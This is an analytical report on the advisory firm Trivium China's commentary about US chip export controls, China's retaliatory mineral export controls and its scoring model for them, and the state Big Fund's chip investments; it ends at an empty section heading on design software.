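# Trivium China on US chip export controls and Chinese semiconductor policy

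## Who Trivium China is and what the US chip rules do

Trivium China is an advisory firm that tracks Chinese government policy for companies and investors. Its analysts have commented at length on the contest over advanced chips that began in October 2022, when the United States sharply tightened its export controls on China. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence for it. The US rules cover the chips that train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. China has responded with its own export controls, mainly on minerals, and with heavy spending on a domestic chip industry.

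### The firm and its analysts

Trivium China started in 2017 with a couple of people in a tiny office and a free newsletter that nobody read, according to the firm's *A new day, a new platform*. Seven years later it had 30 analysts, and it has since advertised a team of 40. It has offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Washington and London, according to Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the Trivium Podcast, now on the Sinica Network* (2025). Clients can subscribe to daily policy updates, commission research, book briefings or keep an analyst on retainer.

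Trivium China advises companies on export-control risk as part of its business. In a July 2025 episode of the firm's podcast, *Dueling AI Development Strategies*, co-founder Andrew Polk said Trivium now had "a pretty specialized offering" for manufacturers whose supply chains China's controls had disrupted. The firm's February 2024 paper *Gaming out China's next export controls on critical minerals* ends by inviting exposed organisations to book a free consultation.

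A firm like Trivium China earns more when clients think the risk is large and hard to understand without help. It also has a reason to advertise the forecasts that came true. When China banned some mineral exports to the US in December 2024, Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* included the line "We hate to say we told you so" and a list of the firm's earlier warnings. The firm also chooses which material to put outside its paywall. Many of its clients do business in China and stand to lose from export controls from either government, which could make its analysts readier to see the harms of controls than the benefits.

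Trivium also has a reason not to exaggerate, because clients act on its forecasts and would presumably leave if it kept raising false alarms. In Trivium China's *Our process*, the firm promises "Facts, not agendas" and says it relies mainly on Chinese-language government documents. The promise proves little, but relying on these documents is useful because outsiders can check claims based on published Chinese notices. They can also check dated predictions. General statements that risk is rising deserve less weight, because they are hard to test and the firm has the most reason to make them.

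Five Trivium analysts are relevant to this report. Polk, who hosts the podcast, earlier advised asset managers and hedge funds, according to *Andrew Polk*, a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Kendra Schaefer was head of tech policy research when she spoke on the podcast in July 2025. She is also a partner in the firm and has been in China since 2002, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Kendra Schaefer*. Cory Combs was head of critical mineral and supply chain research in December 2024. By April 2025 he was an associate director advising government agencies, manufacturers, mining companies and investors on supply chains, according to USCC's *Cory Combs Bio* (2025). Ether Yin, another co-founder, was head of policy research in mid-2025, when Trivium China listed him as a podcast guest. Linghao Bao was a senior analyst in May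 2024, when Fortune (2024) quoted him on China's state chip fund.

### Why AI needs these chips, and why the chips need foreign tools

Training a large AI model takes a vast number of simple calculations, many of them done at the same time. One chip is not enough, so developers link thousands in a data centre, where the chips constantly exchange results. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on how many calculations it does per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

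The American company Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to an estimate in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia's lead comes partly from CUDA, the software programmers use to build AI systems for its chips. A customer who leaves Nvidia must again solve many hard software problems that CUDA already solves.

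Nvidia designs chips but has them made in factories, or "fabs", run by companies such as TSMC in Taiwan. Design depends on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out and tests the billions of transistors on a chip. Three companies dominate the EDA market, and all have most of their staff in the United States. Fabs need machines that only a few firms can build. CSIS found that no advanced fab in the world runs without US technology, and many need the American supplier's engineers on site to repair and adjust the equipment.

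The hardest machine to replace is the lithography tool, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. ASML of the Netherlands dominates this market. Its most advanced tools use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which is too coarse for the finest patterns, but a fab can compensate by splitting a pattern into parts and exposing the same layer several times. This method is slow and costly, and each extra exposure increases the chance of error.

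Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than phone chips because AI chips are bigger. *All In*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group on the US rules of October 2023, roughly illustrates this. About 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors fit on one wafer. If 20 random defects each ruin one chip, 580 survive, a yield of 97 percent. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, has more than eight times the area, so only 66 fit. The same 20 defects leave 46, a yield of 70 percent. A Chinese fab with older tools can therefore make decent phone processors but still struggle to make AI chips at a tolerable cost.

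### October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued rules aimed at all these dependencies.

According to CSIS, BIS required a licence to sell an AI chip to China if the chip both performed at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to exempt chips for games consoles and other stand-alone machines. Officials told sellers to expect refusal, so the requirement amounted to a ban. It applied to every buyer operating in China, including American companies with data centres there.

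A Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by designing its own chip and having it made abroad. BIS invoked the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made in other countries with US technology. Every advanced fab uses American equipment, so any fab that made high-end AI chips for a Chinese designer would risk losing its supply of that equipment.

BIS next restricted equipment for making logic chips (processors) at roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or better, and storage memory with 128 or more layers. Chinese plants already working at these levels, such as those of the contract chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, lost access to a wider range of equipment, including older models. BIS also restricted components, to keep Chinese toolmakers from building substitutes.

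The last element barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, even when no American product was involved. This surprised the industry. An article carried by WITA, the Washington International Trade Association, described panic on social media among engineers on both sides of the Pacific. Rhodium Group recounted how Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC rushed to seek licences for their own fabs in China. Three weeks later BIS published answers to common questions, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff summarised in *Just the Facts*. The limits on US persons did not cover clerical work such as arranging a shipment. Each building on a company's campus counted as a separate facility, so a supplier might still serve an older production line in the building next door.

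CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the package the most expansive export control action in decades. Earlier US policy had aimed to keep America about two generations ahead in chip technology. The new rules went further by cutting off support for existing plants, which threatened to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

Trivium sells its first reactions to subscribers, so only the titles and opening lines are public. Trivium China's *Small yard is no longer small* (2022), dated 19 October, plays on "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strictly guarding a few sensitive technologies and leaving other trade alone. Its public lines concern an interview with Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, whose message Trivium summed up as a wish to stay ahead of China for as long as possible. Two days later, Trivium China's *Bidenlocks & the 3 chips*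 (2022) relayed "good news" for ASML, which expected the rules to affect only 5 percent of its order backlog. Trivium China's *Collateral damage* (2022), of 31 October, opens with the BIS answers and an industry still working out the effects. These fragments show that Trivium thought the rules were broad, but not what it expected them to achieve.

Trivium China was more definite in its February 2024 research, writing that Beijing saw the October 2022 controls, like the earlier sanctions on the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, as an attempt to contain China's economic and technological rise. Washington's repeated assurances that it was only protecting national security had not changed this view. Trivium did not quote a Chinese official to support this, but others had reached the same conclusion. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* had predicted that the rules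 would confirm Beijing's existing belief that the US wanted to contain China, and make it redouble its drive for self-reliance (making critical technology at home).

CSIS described the rules as "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry, which is close to Beijing's reading of them. The same analysis held that Washington was not trying to push the whole Chinese economy into recession. But Beijing's perception matters more than Washington's intention for predicting what China does next, and Trivium's later work on retaliation starts from that perception.

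### The allies' controls and the tightening of 2023 and 2024

US rules alone left a gap, because Japan and the Netherlands also make equipment that advanced fabs need. Under US pressure, both governments introduced their own controls. According to Trivium China's chronology, Japan finalised its rules on 23 May 2023 and the Netherlands followed on 30 June. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September, with a grace period until 1 January 2024.

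Trivium overstated the effect of these steps when it wrote that they were "effectively shutting off all avenues" to the equipment for advanced chips. The Dutch licence requirement began with ASML's NXT:2000i, a model released in 2018, and left older DUV machines on sale. In autumn 2023, Rhodium Group noted that Huawei was already selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor SMIC had presumably made with DUV tools.

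On 17 October 2023, BIS responded to both problems, the older machines and a gap in its chip rules. The ban had covered only chips that met both the processing power and connection speed thresholds, so a designer could keep most of the processing power and slow down the connection. Within months of the 2022 rules, Nvidia was offering China cut-down chips, the A800 and H800.

The new test dropped connection speed and looked at two other quantities. One is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw computing power. The other is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needed a licence, again with refusal the likely answer, if

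- its TPP was 4,800 or more, or
- its TPP was 1,600 or more and its density at least 5.92.

The A100, for example, has a density of 6.04 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of about 4,990, just over the first limit of 4,800. If a designer cut the chip in half and sold customers twice as many, each half would have a TPP of about 2,500, well under that limit, but its density would still be 6.04, so the second limit would apply. BIS also asked for advance notice of sales of chips just under these limits. It put two leading Chinese designers, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

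BIS extended its lithography limits to a machine two generations older than the NXT:2000i. It claimed authority over such tools no matter how little American content they had, but exempted countries with equivalent controls. It also widened the chip rules to cover buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China.

US officials presented much of this as closing loopholes. Schaefer said on the July 2025 podcast that Beijing had seen the loophole-closing under Biden as a major expansion. Beijing's view seems fair, given how many products and countries the 2023 rules added.

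The Biden administration issued its last large package of chip controls on China on 2 December 2024. Trivium China listed its contents: controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three categories of software tools, 140 additions to the Entity List, and a wider foreign direct product rule. The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. This mattered because a Chinese firm that could make a good processor would still need this memory. China announced its ban on mineral exports to the US within a day.

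### The rules in December 2026

The US has since tightened its controls and then loosened them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and later that year it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with US rules, and then the more powerful H200.

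Loosening the worldwide rule apparently had the side effect of letting Chinese companies such as Alibaba buy servers with Nvidia's top Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in places like Singapore and Malaysia, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that such sales need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Officials disagreed over whether the loophole had ever legally existed, according to *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026).

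The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS (2026) stated in its announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

- Advanced AI chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
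- Chips anywhere in the world need a licence if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that rents substantial computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 2,400 A100s.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is now formally gone.

The earlier restrictions on chipmaking equipment remain in force, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

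## How Trivium explains and predicts China's mineral export controls

Trivium's analysts think Beijing uses mineral controls mainly to respond to foreign moves, and that it tries to keep each response proportionate. Combs (2025), in *Security Holism*, his written testimony to the USCC, described the aim as "symbolically and materially tit-for-tat retaliation". The response matches symbolically because China restricts minerals that go into chips when the US and its allies restrict chips, and materially because it does a comparable amount of harm.

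Combs gave a practical reason for China to restrict mineral exports. China sells more to the US than it buys, so it loses more when both countries impose the same tariff. Mineral controls can make up the difference at little cost to China, because the mineral trade is small compared with the industries that depend on it. Rivals would need years to open mines and would still lack the skills to refine the ore, which Combs considers a worse bottleneck than mining. The controls can also hurt the US indirectly, for example when a Japanese magnet maker runs out of raw material or when world prices jump.

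### The evidence from dates

Much of Trivium's case rests on timing:

- On 30 June 2023 the Netherlands issued rules restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. On 3 July China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need a licence from August.
- On 17 October 2023 the US tightened its chip rules. On 20 October China announced a licence requirement for high-grade graphite, which goes into batteries and chip equipment.
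- On 2 December 2024 the US issued its next large package. On 3 December China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.

The pattern continued in 2025, when US tariffs were the trigger. China imposed export controls on five more minerals three days after a tariff announcement in February, and on seven rare earths two days after another in April. Rare earths are 17 chemically similar elements, several of which are essential for strong magnets.

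Combs's timeline contains seven rounds of mineral-related controls, and five came within three days of a foreign move, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. He described one of the other two, the antimony controls of September 2024, as a warning "amid rising tensions", with no particular trigger. He said the other, the December 2023 ban on exporting rare-earth processing technology, was meant to protect China's own industry, although Trivium China had earlier called it a warning shot. If a control can be a reply, a warning or ordinary industrial policy, the thesis is compatible with almost any timing.

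China was also slow to respond to the largest provocation, the US rules of October 2022. Its first mineral controls came nine months later. Combs attributes the delay to the need to build legal and customs machinery, and thinks Beijing probably prepared later controls in advance and waited for an occasion to impose them. This is plausible, since technical control lists take time to draft. But if so, a foreign move may explain when a control appeared without explaining why Beijing wanted it.

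China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's export controls, officially justifies them on security grounds. Trivium counters that China had years to protect its security interests this way but did so only after foreign governments acted. MOFCOM has also become more open about its reasons. When a reporter asked about the December 2024 ban, it responded by listing complaints about American export controls.

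Combs mistakenly listed graphite among the minerals covered by that ban and left out antimony. In Notice 46, MOFCOM (2024) barred sales to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and "superhard materials" such as synthetic diamond. For graphite, it ordered only stricter checks on the buyer and the intended use. Polk and Combs had reported the rules correctly in Trivium China's note that week, so this looks like a slip in the testimony. The error doesn't affect the argument about timing, but it would matter a good deal to an American battery maker.

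### How licensing hurts before anyone refuses a licence

In February 2024 Trivium reported that Chinese exports of gallium, germanium and graphite had fallen, although as far as the firm could tell, Beijing was still approving the applications it received. Trivium attributed the fall to foreign buyers changing their purchasing for fear of being cut off. That fear had a precedent in 2010, when China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan for two months during a dispute over a detained Chinese ship's captain.

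If Trivium was right, a licensing rule can disrupt trade even if no applications are refused. But the firm gave no figures, and slow paperwork could have had the same effect. On Trivium's podcast in May 2025, Combs estimated that the first rare-earth magnet licences had taken about five weeks, even though they were for uncontroversial buyers in Europe and Southeast Asia.

### The risk model of February 2024

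Trivium then tried to predict which minerals Beijing would control next. It took the 73 minerals on at least one official list of critical minerals from the US, the EU, Japan or China, and scored them on five criteria:

- Foreign governments' priorities: 5 points if the mineral is on the US list, 5 for the EU's and 3 for Japan's.
- Foreign industry's needs: 5 points each if it is a key input for semiconductors, batteries or dual-use technology (technology with civilian and military uses), and 3 for other high-tech manufacturing.
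- Chinese dominance: 5 points if China has more than 75 percent of world extraction, 3 if more than 50 percent and 1 if more than 25 percent, and the same again for processing.
- Dependence on imports: minus 5, 3 or 1, at the same thresholds, for the share of raw material that China buys abroad.
- Dependence on exports: minus 5, 3 or 1, again at the same thresholds, for the share of its output that China sells abroad.

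The deductions reflect Trivium's view that Beijing avoids controls that would hurt its own manufacturers or mining companies.

Tungsten came first with 33 points. Trivium published totals without a breakdown, so the breakdown here is a reconstruction. Tungsten is on all three foreign lists, which gives it 13 points. China has 81 percent of production, and if it has a similar share of processing, dominance adds 10. China exports only about 19 percent of its output and imports little, so tungsten loses no points. The remaining 10 points would come from two of the five-point industries. Military technology is clearly one, and semiconductors are probably the other, although Trivium's description of tungsten does not mention them.

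Magnesium's published score of 28 can be reproduced in the same way, by adding 13 points for the lists, 8 for industries and 10 for dominance, then subtracting 3 because China exports over half its output. For copper, the same method doesn't give the published score of 27. Trivium counted copper on one list (5 points), called it critical to every industry in the model (18) and put China's share of world smelting at about a third (1). Those points add up to 24, before any deduction for imported ore. Trivium adjusted its weights in March 2024, which may have caused the mismatch.

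Trivium criticised other analysts for judging China's options by Western vulnerabilities. Yet in Trivium's own model, 31 of the 41 points a mineral can earn come from foreign lists and industries. Copper could therefore make the top nine even though China mines little of it.

### How the nine minerals fared

By April 2025 China had controlled five of the nine minerals that Trivium named, at least in some forms.

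| Mineral | Score | China's share of world output, per Trivium | Under Chinese control by April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 33 | 81% | Yes, some forms |
| Rare earths | 30 | 68% of mining | Yes, 7 of 17 elements |
| Vanadium | 30 | 68% | No |
| Magnesium | 28 | 88% | No |
| Copper | 27 | About a third of smelting | No |
| Indium | 25 | 66% of refining | Yes, some compounds |
| Titanium | 25 | 36% of the main ore | No |
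| Antimony | 24 | 48% of mining | Yes |
| Bismuth | 24 | 80% of refining | Yes |

China also controlled tellurium and molybdenum, which Trivium had not named. The model predicted five of the seven newly controlled minerals, counting the rare earths as one, as Trivium did.

This is far better than chance. China had already controlled gallium, germanium and graphite when Trivium published its list, which left 70 candidates. A random draw of nine from those 70 would include 0.9 of the seven on average, and would include five or more about once in 5,000 draws.

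Someone who follows the mineral trade could simply pick the minerals that China dominates instead of guessing at random. China has a market share above half in six of Trivium's nine minerals, and it imposed export controls on four of those six. Of the other three, it controlled only antimony. Among these nine, then, the simple rule has a slightly better hit rate than Trivium's model (67 percent against 56) but misses antimony. The comparison is rough because Trivium did not publish scores for the other minerals, and China may dominate many that it never controlled. Still, it suggests that much of the model's success came from Chinese market share, which anyone could look up.

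The ranking within the nine minerals did not help predict which ones China would restrict. China imposed export controls on two of the top five and three of the bottom four. Antimony, which Trivium advertised as a success in December 2024, had tied for last place. Trivium had also checked the model against gallium, germanium and graphite, which scored highly, but it already knew about those controls when it built the model.

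Some of the hits were also only partial, because China controlled only certain forms of the mineral. The appendix to Combs's testimony shows that the February 2025 controls covered indium phosphide and two other indium compounds, but not indium metal. Trivium had stressed indium's use in screens, so a screen maker who stockpiled the metal on this advice would have prepared for a control that didn't come. China controlled molybdenum, one of the misses, only as a fine powder for missile parts.

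China's next large package, in October 2025, included none of the four remaining minerals. The 2026 moves that Trivium's podcast discussed that September did not include them either, and mostly targeted named companies.

### The forecasts of May 2025

The dates of China's mineral controls and the lists of minerals they cover are only a loose test of the thesis. Two Trivium analysts made more specific forecasts in late May 2025, after reports that the US government had told suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. The two governments had agreed to a 90-day tariff truce in Geneva earlier that month.

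In Trivium China's podcast episode *Weaponizing supply chains*, Yin thought it very likely that China would respond to Washington's software limits by holding up the merger of two American companies, Synopsys and Ansys. Synopsys sells chip-design software, and the deal needed approval from China's market regulator. Yin thought the regulator might let the deadline pass or offer approval in exchange for an end to the limits. The regulator approved the deal, with conditions, in July 2025, soon after Washington had lifted the limits. The timing fits Yin's bargaining scenario but doesn't prove there was a trade.

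Yin also expected China to make rare-earth licences harder for American companies to get, without adding new elements to the control list. Controlling more elements would hurt buyers worldwide, and Yin thought Beijing wanted to target the US. Within two weeks, however, the two governments were negotiating an easing, and at talks in London on 9 and 10 June China agreed to approve qualified applications. China added no new elements over the summer, as Yin had predicted, but it did add some in October.

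Schaefer did not expect China to escalate unprovoked in the near future. She compared its behaviour to Pavlovian training, in which each American move gets a predictable response, and said Washington had never noticed it was being trained. She thought Beijing might drop its caution after a severe enough US measure, such as a binding rule against Huawei's AI chips.

### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

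On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List or a separate list of military users. Ten days later MOFCOM issued its widest controls so far. It added five rare earths and some battery materials and processing equipment. It claimed authority over certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It also adopted its own 50 percent ownership rule.

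American officials said the move came "out of the blue" and called it an escalation. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor who advises MOFCOM, disagreed in an essay published in English as Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. He counted about 20 new US restrictions since the mid-September talks in Madrid. He also argued that China had copied American methods, including the foreign direct product rule and the content thresholds for foreign goods. China's list of restricted foreign entities had 82 names, while the US list had more than 1,100 from mainland China alone, so the same ownership rule caught far fewer companies when China applied it.

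Cui also reported a counterargument he attributed to Rush Doshi, an American China specialist. Doshi argued that to match the Chinese rules, Washington would have to require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with US technology. Doshi seems right about the breadth of the rules. Cui's comparison of the two lists shows that China singled out fewer companies, but the new licence requirement covered trade between countries outside the dispute.

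China acted after a provocation, as Schaefer forecast. But the US took some 20 measures in under a month, so almost any Chinese action then would have followed one. Cui conceded that China had been preparing for years to apply its controls abroad. He also wrote that reciprocity need not mean replies "equal in scale". On that definition, the claim that Beijing retaliates in kind still holds, but the claim that it retaliates in proportion means little.

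In the May episode, Polk accurately predicted October's misunderstanding between Beijing and Washington. He said that Beijing believed it could retaliate in a carefully measured way without escalating, while Washington would treat any retaliation as escalation.

### Which controls apply in December 2026

In November 2025, MOFCOM began a one-year suspension of the ban on selling gallium and germanium to the US. It has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension also covers antimony, superhard materials and the stricter checks on graphite. China still forbids sales of any dual-use goods to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted.

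Exporters still need licences. The White House had announced that China would issue general licences amounting to the "de facto removal" of all the controls it had imposed since 2023, but CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* pointed out that MOFCOM suspended only the ban and did not mention the older licensing rules.

Combs anticipated this outcome in May 2025. He said China might move gallium and germanium from prohibition back to licensing, but that taking minerals off the control list altogether was a much bigger step. He argued that Beijing would not take that step for rare earths because it would lose leverage it could keep without using, it would in effect admit that its security justification had been a pretext, and buyers could not force it to act because they had no other suppliers. This is one of Trivium's better predictions. The April 2025 licence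 requirement for seven rare earths is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

China's October 2025 rules are on hold until 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps Washington's ownership rule on hold until the same date. Both governments announced their extensions on 9 November. The matching dates support Trivium's view that Beijing also responds in kind when Washington holds back.

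The evidence on whether China responds proportionately was still mixed in 2026. On Trivium China's podcast that September, Combs called China's recent responses "all proportionate in terms of impact". The US telecoms regulator had spent the summer restricting Chinese companies, and China had responded each time. China also blacklisted two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The guest, Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University, agreed that Beijing calibrates its moves carefully but said its responses to the regulator were not symmetrical.

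The two also disagreed about whom Beijing wants to hurt. Combs argued that it aims at the US military and treats commercial damage as a side effect. He said that when a factory shutdown at Ford showed that the rare-earth controls had hit carmakers, China quietly let supplies through. He also said that most rejected buyers had failed to prove that the material would not end up with a defence contractor. Medeiros replied that refusing magnets to makers of electric-car motors didn't look like a security measure. Neither man offered figures on refusals.

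The latest test came on 15 November 2026, when BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. Judging by its past behavior, China could have responded within days by letting its suspended mineral ban return on schedule. Instead, it extended the suspension nine days after the US rule. Beijing may have responded in some other way, but it apparently valued the truce more than an immediate response through mineral controls.

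### Plans for a more systematic regime

China also restricts technology exports to keep its industrial lead, a purpose that has little to do with retaliation. Combs described a catalogue of restricted civilian technologies in Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls* (June 2026). The catalogue dates from 2001 and covers know-how such as advanced battery-cathode production and crop breeding.

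Researchers at four state-affiliated institutes had called the management of this catalogue "weak" in a paper that March. They proposed that a technology should have to pass three tests before China restricts it:

- Necessity: the technology is strategically important and China leads the world in it.
- Feasibility: it is mature enough to control, and buyers can't easily get it elsewhere.
- Impact: a restriction would not cost China more than its rivals.

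In a trial run, the researchers found 63 technologies in which China leads or is competing for the lead. They lacked the time and data to check whether buyers had alternatives or what restrictions would cost, so the 63 have not passed all three tests. Combs rightly warned against reading them as a list of coming controls or a guide to retaliation. But he gave no evidence for his claim that such research doesn't get published in China unless the leadership wants options.

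Four months later MOFCOM proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would give open-source exports simpler licensing.

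These exemptions resemble the researchers' tests. Restricting what buyers can already download is pointless, and Chinese companies would lose sales if ordinary foreign customers were blocked. The resemblance doesn't show that MOFCOM used the framework, since any sensible regulator might make the same exceptions. The draft is further along than the list of 63. Until MOFCOM finalizes the draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

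## What Trivium says about the Big Fund and chip self-reliance

China's drive to make its own chips began before the US export controls of October 2022. Much of the money comes from the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the government set up in 2014. Trivium's analysts think the controls made the drive far more urgent, but the firm's chip specialist doubts that more state support can now speed up the hardest part.

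### How the Big Fund works

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. China's Ministry of Finance has the largest stake in the third phase, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments, according to *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024). *China is investigating significantly more money in its chip industry*, from All About Industries, noted that large companies and private investors also contribute to the fund.

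The fund raised 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in 2014, 204.1 billion ($28.7 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The third phase, which will run for 15 years, is about as big as the first two combined and close to the $53 billion in incentives that the US CHIPS Act offered chipmakers.

A deal from October 2026 shows how the fund shares the cost of a new factory with other investors. The contract chipmaker Hua Hong had set up a company for its third fab in Wuxi, and the deal raised that company's capital from under $7 million to $4.17 billion. A sub-fund of the Big Fund's third phase took 15 percent, or about $625 million. A Wuxi investment company took 20 percent and a state policy-finance vehicle took 14 percent, leaving Hua Hong's own companies with a narrow majority, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股*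 (2026).

The fund can later exchange such a stake for shares in the parent company. In June 2026 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, bought the 49 percent of a Beijing subsidiary that it did not own from five shareholders, including the Big Fund. SMIC paid with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), and the fund became its third-largest shareholder. Cao (2026) presented the deal in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* as a sign that Beijing still relies on the fund to pay for expansion. But a share swap brings in no new cash. The fund gained stock in a listed company, which is easier to sell than a stake in a factory.

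The Big Fund's first two phases mainly paid for chip factories. SMIC and the memory maker YMTC are the best-known successes, although YMTC's rise stalled when the US blacklisted it in December 2022. The third phase has moved towards equipment, materials, computing chips and advanced packaging (ways of joining several chips into one unit), according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

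In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the Big Fund's head and the chief executive of the company that manages its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024.

Lim also recounted the failure of Wuhan Hongxin, a company that aimed to rival TSMC and hired one of Taiwan's most famous chip engineers. It began building in 2018 and closed in June 2021, after fraud and mismanagement, without producing any chips for sale. But its backer was the Wuhan city government, so the case is better evidence against local governments' chip ventures than against the Big Fund.

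### Was Beijing "more confident"?

In March 2024, before the Big Fund's third phase was official, Trivium China's *The Big Fund is getting back to big business* (2024) relayed renewed rumours of a 300 billion yuan round, which Reuters had first reported the previous September. When the fund announced an even larger sum that May, Linghao Bao told Fortune that Beijing was "now more confident China will make meaningful progress in semiconductors", citing the size of the fundraising, which he said "speaks for itself".

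Size alone is weak evidence of confidence, because a worried government would also spend more. Bao could have pointed out that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 phones, which came out in August 2023 and surprised analysts and the Biden administration. But that probably didn't prompt the third phase, because Reuters reported the plan only a month later and a fundraising round this large takes time to prepare.

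The fund's later investments are a better test. At the launch, Chan, in *China Big Fund kicks off 3rd phase capital support*, expected it to favour AI computing, high-bandwidth memory and lithography. The headlines collected in DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* show a more varied record:

- January 2025: an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan.
- June 2025: a plan to concentrate on lithography and chip-design software.
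- September 2025: a stake in a unit of the equipment maker Piotech that works on hybrid bonding, a way of connecting stacked chips.
- November 2025: an investment in Nantong Crystal, a materials supplier.
- March 2026: an investment in Galbot, which makes humanoid robots.
- November 2026: a shift towards large fabs and the purchase of equipment companies.

The Piotech deal is partly a way around US controls. Stacking chips can raise performance without finer circuits, and TrendForce (2025) said China hopes to use it to "leapfrog" its competitors. The investment makes sense for a government that expects to lack the best lithography tools for some time. Hua Hong's Wuxi fab will make speciality chips, which generally use older processes. None of these deals funded lithography or design software, the two weaknesses the fund had planned to focus on, though companies that fear US sanctions have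 good reason not to disclose such deals.

Bao was right that Beijing was willing to bet heavily on chips. But the known investments suggest it was confident in the industry as a whole, not that it expected to catch up soon at the cutting edge.

### Chips in the 2026–2030 plan

Bao was less optimistic in March 2026, when he discussed China's new Five-Year Plan on Trivium China's podcast episode *15th FYP Deep Dive*. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies. Bao said officials typically reserve such language for when they feel they are stuck or need to go faster. He thought China had the talent, data and energy for AI but lacked the computing power.

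He also thought Beijing could do little more to help SMIC make more AI processors. Extra policy support would be like "pushing on a string", because the remaining problems were engineering problems that would take time to solve. Two years earlier he had said that the industry needed more money and that "doubling down is the right move". The two statements are compatible if the earlier one was about the whole industry and the later one was about its most advanced chips. But it would have been too optimistic to read the earlier statement as a forecast of quick progress in AI chips.

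Combs pointed out that the plan has an entire section on self-reliance. It calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. He noted that the phrase "extraordinary measures" had already appeared in an October 2025 preview, and that the final plan hardly clarified its meaning.

Bao saw more promise in using existing chips better. Chips that a company buys for itself are often idle, while a cloud provider can rent the same chips to many customers. He compared the two to owning a car and taking an Uber. By his figures, only 28 percent of Chinese organisations used the cloud in 2022, against 60 percent in the US. State-owned companies prefer their own servers for data security, and local governments have built data centres that they don't know how to run.

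Beijing also wants a national network that pools computing power, but this could reduce Alibaba and the other large cloud companies to interchangeable suppliers. Bao noted that these companies were absent from a recent closed-door discussion of the network, and he doubted that it would produce quick results.

### Design software, a remaining weakness

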